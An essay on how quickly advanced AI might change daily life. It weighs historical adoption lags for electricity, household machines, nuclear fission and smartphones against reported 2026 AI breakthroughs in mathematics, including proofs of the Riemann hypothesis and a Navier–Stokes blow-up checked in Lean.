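An AI that could do most jobs would still change little until employers used it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, calls the speed of diffusion a "crux", meaning a question on which people's forecasts depend. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text.

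Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is one of the main sources for the fast view. In Sarma and colleagues' summary of the argument, highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, solve the problems that delay their own deployment and learn on the job. Earlier technologies could do none of this. A factory that bought electric motors had to rearrange its machines, and a company that buys accounting software has to train its staff. An AI that learned on the job could read the company's files, ask colleagues how they do things and take over one task at a time. The company would have to change little more than it does when it hires a person. Competition between firms and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt.

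The argument is convincing for only some barriers. A capable AI could write its own training manual and connect itself to an old database, but it couldn't grant itself a medical licence, accept legal liability or make a trade union drop its opposition. Sarma and colleagues' reasons to expect slow diffusion include regulation, liability, labour opposition, and the need for robots and infrastructure to do physical work. The same system might therefore spread quickly through marketing agencies but hardly at all through hospitals.

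The evidence in the review is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Denmark found minimal economic effects through early 2024. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Supporters of the fast view respond that such studies reveal little about far more capable systems. They may be right, but this means their view cannot be tested until those systems exist. Sarma and colleagues accept that the question may not be resolved before then.

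Many AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between AI that can do every task and the full automation of labour. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Different wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so the 69-year gap is only a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that many of these researchers don't expect more capable AI to remove every other obstacle to automation.

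### The normal technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow change. They introduced it in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an AI Snake Oil essay which argues that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society as those technologies did, but over decades.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from AI research to social change into four stages. Developers invent a capability, they turn it into a product, users learn to work with the product, and organisations, professions and laws adapt to it. For example, a hospital can't use a model that reads X-rays until somebody builds software that works with its patient records. Doctors then have to learn which of the model's findings to trust. After that, the hospital may need different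 staff, and insurers and courts have to decide who pays and who is liable. A more intelligent model would help a good deal with the software, but it wouldn't settle who is liable.

Progress is especially slow where mistakes can kill. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are plain. This example is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the old equipment remains in use for reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

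Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the significance of ChatGPT's first 100 million users. They point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million, and that having access to a tool is different from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

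The 1 percent figure can support either side, however. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of thinking rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching to it automatically. One change in the product altered a habit that had seemed stubborn. Some of the delay in diffusion may therefore be much easier to remove than the comparison with electricity implies.

They don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to produce superintelligence, because a system cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be entirely wrong, which is a reason not to simply average their forecast with a faster one. When supporters of a fast scenario asked what 2027 would look like,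 they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025".

### The argument in autumn 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor list their later work in *At a glance*. In February 2026, they and Stephan Rabanser tried to measure the gap between what an AI agent can do and what it does reliably. In June, they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In August, they concluded from early evidence in two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

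In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit transformation more than progress in capabilities does. But they now emphasise that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. They also want evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor had seen little reason to discuss a year earlier. On 10 November the three announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

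The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will learn to do everything people can do, and do it better. If it does, theahura argues, then almost by definition people will have no jobs left. The post's simple recipe for getting there is to pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train the next model on the recordings. This could well narrow the reliability gap. But the dispute is also about how quickly institutions adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that AI will master every task and still expect courts and hospitals to take decades to reorganize around it.

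### What a lopsided system looks like

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and independent mathematicians confirmed that it passed the check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend very far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

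A system that was superhuman at some research but poor at ordinary jobs would excel at tasks it could attempt many times and check quickly. It would do badly where feedback is slow, instructions are vague or one mistake causes lasting harm. Planning a wedding has all these difficulties. No program can verify a seating plan, the caterer takes a week to reply, the couple change their minds, and a planner who books the wrong day doesn't get a second attempt.

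Several reactions to the proof make roughly this distinction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, who expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* ranks fields from deductive to experimental. It considers mathematics and theoretical computer science the most exposed, and physics less so because it still needs experiments to choose between theories. It also says that, for now, the breakthroughs make no difference to its readers' lives. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* doubts that the success will carry over to economic forecasting, because investors and households, unlike prime numbers, respond to predictions.

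Everyday use shows some signs of the same unevenness. In his newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but in many ways less useful. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, he called AI systems remarkably bad at writing. These are one user's impressions, though he does not tend to play down what AI can do.

### How long the gap could last

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the gap between AI's ability to do research and its ability to do other work to close soon. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes his view that models no longer lack intelligence but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". As a precedent, Wang cites models' progress after December 2024, when they began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Over the next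 two years, better knowledge, context and practical execution turned them into capable assistants for coding and cybersecurity.

If the same lag applied to the Riemann proof, systems with comparable ability across ordinary office work would arrive around the end of 2028. This estimate rests on a single case, and a capable assistant still falls well short of replacing an employee. The remaining gaps Wang lists look much like the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades to overcome. The disagreement is largely about how fast know-how and infrastructure can improve.

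According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang expects AI models to become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Yudkowsky's reasoning supports this, since developers can test whether one AI model is better than another. But Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote before the Riemann proof, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, thinks that superintelligent AI researchers, or systems capable of all remote work, might or might not arrive within a year.

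The gap between AI that can do research and AI that can do other computer work seems more likely to last a few years than decades. AI companies have a strong financial reason to close it, and they can collect recordings of office work far more cheaply than they can build laboratories. The gap could last much longer for nursing, plumbing and other physical work, which also requires capable robots. In either case, employers would need additional time to adopt the systems.

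A long gap between AI that can do research and AI that can do everything else would limit the science as well. Most laboratory research needs the planning, coordination and physical skill that ordinary jobs need, as Erdil and Barnett's list of tasks shows. People could provide these skills for a time, but only at human speed. An AI system that stayed poor at them might transform mathematics within a few years and still fall well short of a compressed century in medicine. Superhuman science can therefore coexist most easily with an unchanged daily life if it is confined to the fields that affect daily life least.

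## How long earlier discoveries took to change daily life

The normal technology view rests largely on a comparison with electricity, which took decades to change how people worked and lived. Historians can explain fairly precisely why it took so long. But other discoveries had enormous effects within ten years, and comparing them with electricity shows which obstacles caused the delay.

### Electric motors in old factories

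Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

The electric motor had little effect at first because factory owners fitted it into buildings designed for steam. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the typical steam-powered factory, where one engine turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

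Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. Later plants used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. The largest gains came only when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. With no overhead shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order they were used and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

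David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the productivity gains from electric motors to the 1920s. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before then. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, while electric motors' share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they shared rather than an invention in one or two of them. By the end of that decade, factories had been using electric motors for about 45 years.

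David notes that farsighted engineers had already imagined the transformation by the turn of the century, so a lack of ideas doesn't explain the delay. He and Wright attribute most of it to the old factories, which still worked. An owner with sound shafts, belts and buildings could rarely make money by scrapping them, and Devine reports that some older plants were still turning their line shafts with electric motors in the 1960s. The price of electricity also mattered, and it fell substantially only after 1914–17, as large regional power stations replaced small generators in individual plants. A superhuman engineer in 1900 might have designed a better power station, but mill owners would still have had little reason to scrap working mills.

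David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity growth of the 1920s to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to save labour and keep experienced workers. The two causes are hard to separate, partly because the factory-level records of the US manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 to address part of this gap.

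The boom was also uneven. Total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing over the decade, but by only 14 percent in farming and 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

### The productivity J-curve

Companies adapt to a new technology partly by redesigning procedures, training staff and learning how to manage the result. Much of this work, unlike a new factory building, does not appear in a company's accounts. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this hidden investment makes productivity look worse than it is in a technology's early years and better than it is later.

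Suppose a company with 100 employees sells 100 units a day. Ten employees then spend a year redesigning its procedures around new software. The company sells 90 units a day with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the new procedures are a valuable asset. The next year, the ten return to their old work and the company sells 115 units a day. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, which is too high because part of the gain is a return on the previous year's investment. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

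The three economists use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets missing from its accounts. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that counting such assets for computer hardware and software puts American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. An earlier abstract gives a gap of 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. The gap widened by about 0.35 percentage points a year, which is enough to hide the start of a transformation but not one that is well under way.

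The method depends on investors valuing technology companies correctly. In a stock market bubble, it would count investors' enthusiasm as hidden capital. The J-curve also makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret, because they fit both a great technology in its early years and one that will never have much effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which they associate with the economist Robert Gordon.

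Wages can lag behind output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite "Engels' Pause", a period of about half a century during the British industrial revolution when wages stagnated while industry advanced. A worker could have lived through it without being able to buy much more at the end.

### Adoption lags across countries

Electricity was not unusually slow. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Two later studies with more technologies and fewer countries found similar averages: 42 years for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), and 41 years for 31 technologies in Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

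In these studies, an adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, which the economists infer from the curve of its later use. The average lag understates how long ordinary households wait to benefit, because a technology can arrive in a country long before most people have it. The average also includes many poor countries, so it is too long for rich ones. In a 2008 draft of their study, Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steam-powered merchant ships in 1813, only 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, while Nigeria adopted them in 1959.

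The lags have become much shorter. In the draft, they fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was nearly as steep before 1950 as after it, so it didn't start with computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue indefinitely. Personal computers, which date from 1973, had a lag of about 14 years. If lags kept falling at the same rate from there, they would reach zero for technologies invented after about 2006.

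The newer figures from Fink and colleagues, who work at the World Intellectual Property Organization, show how much the type of technology matters.

| Technology | Year from which the lag counts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
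| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric vehicles are recent technologies, but they did not spread quickly. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, differences between technologies explain 54 percent of the variation in adoption lags, while differences between countries explain only 18 percent.

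The two-year figure for 4G needs some caution because it leaves out the years of development. Fink and colleagues count from 4G's commercial launch in Norway, but they count solar power from a cell made in Bell Labs and electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype. They also measure 4G by how many people live within range of a network, whether or not those people use it. The averages across these studies include only technologies that eventually spread, so a typical discovery probably takes longer than 41 to 45 years to reach daily life, if it ever does.

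### Machines in the American home

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that American domestic life changed far more between 1870 and 1940 than it has since 1970. In 1870 most families carried water and fuel in and waste out, and lit their rooms with candles or oil lamps. By 1940 the typical city home had electricity, gas, running water and a sewer connection, and many had a telephone. Progress was slower in the countryside, and nearly half of all American homes still lacked full plumbing in 1940. Gordon finds that the large changes since 1970 have been mainly in entertainment, communication and information technology, while food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less.

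This contrast barely shows in income figures, since Jones describes steady growth of about 2 percent a year through both periods. Gordon's account also affects how to judge whether daily life has changed little. Most of the home changed slowly in the decades before AI, so if those decades are the standard, a return to the pace of 1870 to 1940 would count as a very large change.

New machines freed less time than people might expect. American labour productivity rose eightfold during the twentieth century, according to *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, the economist Valerie Ramey (2009) linked old time diaries to modern surveys to track housework and other unpaid work at home. Women of prime working age did about six hours less of this work a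 week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men's weekly time rose by 13 hours between 1900 and 2005. Averaged over the entire population, time spent on this work rose slightly.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had offered an explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Machines made each task easier, but families raised their standards and did the tasks more often. A washing machine saves hours per load, but people who own one change their clothes more often. Machines also replaced other people's labour. Many middle-class households had once paid servants or sent their washing out to a laundry, and shops had delivered groceries. With a washing machine and a car, the housewife did the laundry and the shopping herself.

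The timing in Ramey's figures supports Cowan. Two thirds of the fall in women's housework came after 1965, when refrigerators and washing machines were already common and many more women were taking paid jobs. But hours are only one measure of daily life. A woman who spent as long on housework in 1965 as her grandmother had in 1900 no longer hauled water or scrubbed sheets by hand, and her family ate better and wore cleaner clothes. AI could likewise transform goods and care while hardly changing how people spend their time, for instance if an office worker used the time it saved to write longer reports.

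### Nuclear fission and the smartphone

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting. In August 1945, six years and eight months after the discovery, the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs and killed well over 100,000 people. Nuclear weapons have shaped relations between the great powers ever since.

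Within a decade of its discovery, nuclear fission had destroyed daily life in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elsewhere, it had changed very little about how most people spent their time, what work they did, or what goods and care they had. They went to the same jobs, cooked the same meals and did the same housework, but now lived with a risk of sudden destruction that they could do little about.

Peaceful uses of the same discovery spread far more slowly. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, and nuclear power has never provided as much as a fifth of the world's electricity. A government had built and used the bomb within seven years of the discovery, while utilities, regulators and voters were still arguing about nuclear power half a century later. The bomb's speed was exceptional, because few discoveries have given any government such a strong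 reason to hurry. The United States was at war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so it spent about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people on the project.

Smartphones changed habits quickly without any government's help. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and Pew Research Center surveys found that 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 77 percent in late 2016. Within about a decade, people had changed how they found their way, took photographs, kept in touch and filled spare minutes. Most of these changes were in leisure and communication, where Gordon finds the most progress since 1970. The phone changed the length of the working day and the cost of a house much less.

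The smartphone's decade is also shorter than the full time from invention to use. Engineers demonstrated a handheld mobile phone in 1973, and the internet dates from 1983. By the iPhone's release in 2007, the networks, the websites and the habit of carrying a phone already existed. When Altman says that AI has not yet had its iPhone moment, he is comparing it with a product that built on more than thirty years of earlier work. AI products start with some of the same advantages, since people can use them on phones and computers they already own.

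### What separates fast cases from slow ones

How much users have to reorganise explains much of the difference. A factory owner had to replace the building to get the full benefit of electric motors, while a smartphone buyer replaced one phone with another and learned the rest gradually. Even within electrification, the trades that gained most from simply swapping in electric motors adopted them early. Devine reports that in 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing, because printers valued clean power and a steady speed and could have both without changing the shop's layout.

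How quickly a technology spreads also depends on who decides. One person can buy a phone in an afternoon, but a rural family that wanted electric light had to wait for a power company to run a line. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity. Farmers had long wanted it, but private companies saw little profit in serving scattered farms. Cheap federal loans then helped pay for the lines, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten were connected. A beneficial technology can also spread faster when a few people decide for many, as when governments bought COVID-19 vaccines for whole populations.

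Discoveries affect daily life fastest when the people affected don't have to adopt them. The atomic bomb devastated Hiroshima without anyone there having to buy, learn or approve anything. When one actor can impose an effect, its speed depends on that actor's motives and resources, and other people's habits don't protect them. This matters most for the reliability of basic services.

These conditions suggest that the results of superhuman research would reach people at very different speeds. A better algorithm could arrive overnight in an app people already use. Before a new building material could spread, safety codes would have to allow it and architects and builders would have to adopt it, and most people would go on living in existing houses.

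No earlier technology could do the work of its own adoption. If AI can, as Aschenbrenner expects, the average delay for motors, tractors and telephones could overstate the delay for AI.

Electrification suggests that AI could remove only part of the delay. Better planning would have improved factory layouts and perhaps lowered the cost of power, but it would not have made a sound old factory worth scrapping, created the labour shortage of the 1920s or given the owner money to build. Office work faces fewer of these obstacles, because old software and procedures are cheaper to abandon than a brick mill. A new company would have nothing to scrap and could use AI for most of its work from the start. The long lags of the past are therefore a better guide to factories, power grids and housing than to accounting or advertising.

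## How far research has become superhuman by late 2026

These delays start to matter once science itself becomes much faster, as mathematics has. Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved several problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, in one case after a search of less than four days. The evidence for a similar speedup in other sciences is much weaker.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

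In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Forecasters use them to predict the weather and engineers to design aircraft (Freiberger, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, 2026). The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep doing so, or whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing a real one.

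On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti while its energy stays finite. An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the proof survived further scrutiny, it would be by far the most important yet from an AI model.

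The agents found the argument, but OpenAI's staff steered the search. They told some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, and others to find one that breaks down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff passed the most useful ideas between groups.

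The result is also narrower than the headlines suggested. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but the proof does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without one.

Credit for the proof is also disputed. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI followed the same route he and Alpöge had been exploring with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If the model had learned part of the route that way, 88 hours would understate how long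 the discovery took. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that by early December mathematicians had less confidence in this proof than in the later Riemann proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast approximate algorithms, and an answer to a question about operator algebras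 that had been open since the 1940s.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals on 29 November. The withdrawal rate is low, but it reflects only the errors found so far. About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

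Opinions of the papers' value vary widely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era.

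If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems it tried. A mathematician who needed the answer to one particular question would probably not have got it. But a system that can attempt thousands of problems at three hours each can fail at most of them and still solve more in a month than any mathematics department. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That list would help show which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

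### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below a given number. For one million, the estimate is 78,627, which is 129 more than the true number of 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about how large this error can become.

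Bernhard Riemann linked the error to a formula now called the zeta function. It takes a complex number, which has two parts and corresponds to a point on a flat map, and returns another number. Its zeros are the inputs for which it returns zero, and some of them lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a first part, called the real part, of exactly one half, so they lie on a single vertical line. Each of these other zeros adds a kind of wave to the error in the prime count, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster the wave grows.

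There are about 18 billion trillion primes below 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate of that count is wrong by less than three trillion. In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claims a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That would still allow an error of roughly a billion trillion.

Computers had already checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But there are infinitely many zeros, so checking examples could never settle the matter.

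Anthropic said in August that it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* summarises Alpöge's account, in which he began serious work on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November, and he and Claude extended it to a generalised form of the hypothesis the next day. He says he chose the direction, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and used mathematics he has not mastered. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI for about twelve years, released an incomplete proof of his own. Solving a problem in six weeks that people had failed to solve in 167 years meets the definition of superhuman science, though a skilled mathematician directed the work.

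### What the Lean check established

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading a proof has to follow its ideas, but Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which checks whether each step follows from the basic axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel works quite differently from an AI model. It applies fixed rules literally, so it doesn't matter whether Claude wrote the proof or how persuasive the reasoning looks.

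A program that passes the kernel could still fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example by stating an easier theorem. The checkers could rule this out because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement, long before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement.

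The code might also have assumed what it was meant to prove, but Sutherland found that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Lean's kernel could still have had a bug, so mathematicians ran the proof through several independently written checkers, one of which finished in just over three minutes. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

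On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certificate, which covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover its generalisation to a family of similar functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the even broader versions that mathematicians have proposed.

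Checking proofs by machine used to be far too slow to confirm new results quickly. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, from August 2025, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that translating a one-page textbook proof into code a computer can check takes several days or even weeks. By autumn 2026, AI systems could write this code themselves, which removed one of the main limits on how quickly mathematicians could trust a new result.

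Nobody yet understands the whole proof, however, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The article also reports that early reviewers think the main idea adapts methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of related problems solved decades ago, to the ordinary whole numbers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation. Datta reports that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, which suggests that the central argument may be much shorter than the first version.

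The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the earliest possible award would be around the end of 2028. As of December, no journal had published a full, human-readable account of the proof.

### From a theorem to a household

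A theorem can affect a household only if it lets somebody do something new, such as run a faster program or send a message more securely. Engineers then have to build it into a product that people use. The encryption method RSA, for example, rests on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman designed RSA in 1977, and it reached households in the mid-1990s, when web browsers began using it to protect card payments.

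The Riemann proof mostly stops at the first step because mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis. Many published results assume it or its generalised form. The proof makes those results secure, which matters a great deal to mathematicians, but anyone who wanted to build something on them could already have done so.

Testing for primes is a good example. To create an RSA key, a computer has to find large primes by testing candidates. The usual test repeats a calculation, each time with a randomly chosen smaller number. A candidate that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 40 rounds is less than one in a trillion trillion. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a programmer can replace the random numbers with a fixed list and be certain of the answer. For the primes in a typical RSA key, the list has about a million entries.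 With the new proof, programmers can therefore remove a negligible risk by doing 25,000 times as much work, which they have no reason to do.

The proof doesn't show anyone how to break RSA either. An attacker would need to split a very large number into its two prime factors, and knowing how primes are spread out overall does not reveal which two someone chose. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

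Much the same applies to OpenAI's results. Aircraft designers calculate approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations and test models in wind tunnels. They never relied on a guarantee that the exact solutions stay smooth, so losing it doesn't affect their work. If the Unique Games proof holds, then under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast program can guarantee better answers to certain scheduling and routing problems than known methods do. Researchers can then stop looking for one, and delivery companies can keep using their current methods.

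Cryptography is probably the branch of mathematics where a discovery could affect households fastest. The encryption that protects bank accounts relies on the assumption that large numbers are hard to factor. If an AI system found a fast way to factor them, it would undermine that encryption, and an attacker could use the method without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Geekweek mentions that Anthropic announced further research in cryptography on 30 November.

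### What changed for mathematicians

Mathematicians are the one group whose work has clearly changed. For most of the subject's history, finding a proof was harder than reading one, but AI can now produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed by even the list of summaries for OpenAI's manuscripts, which was about 40 pages long. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland expects mathematicians to spend years studying the Riemann proof.

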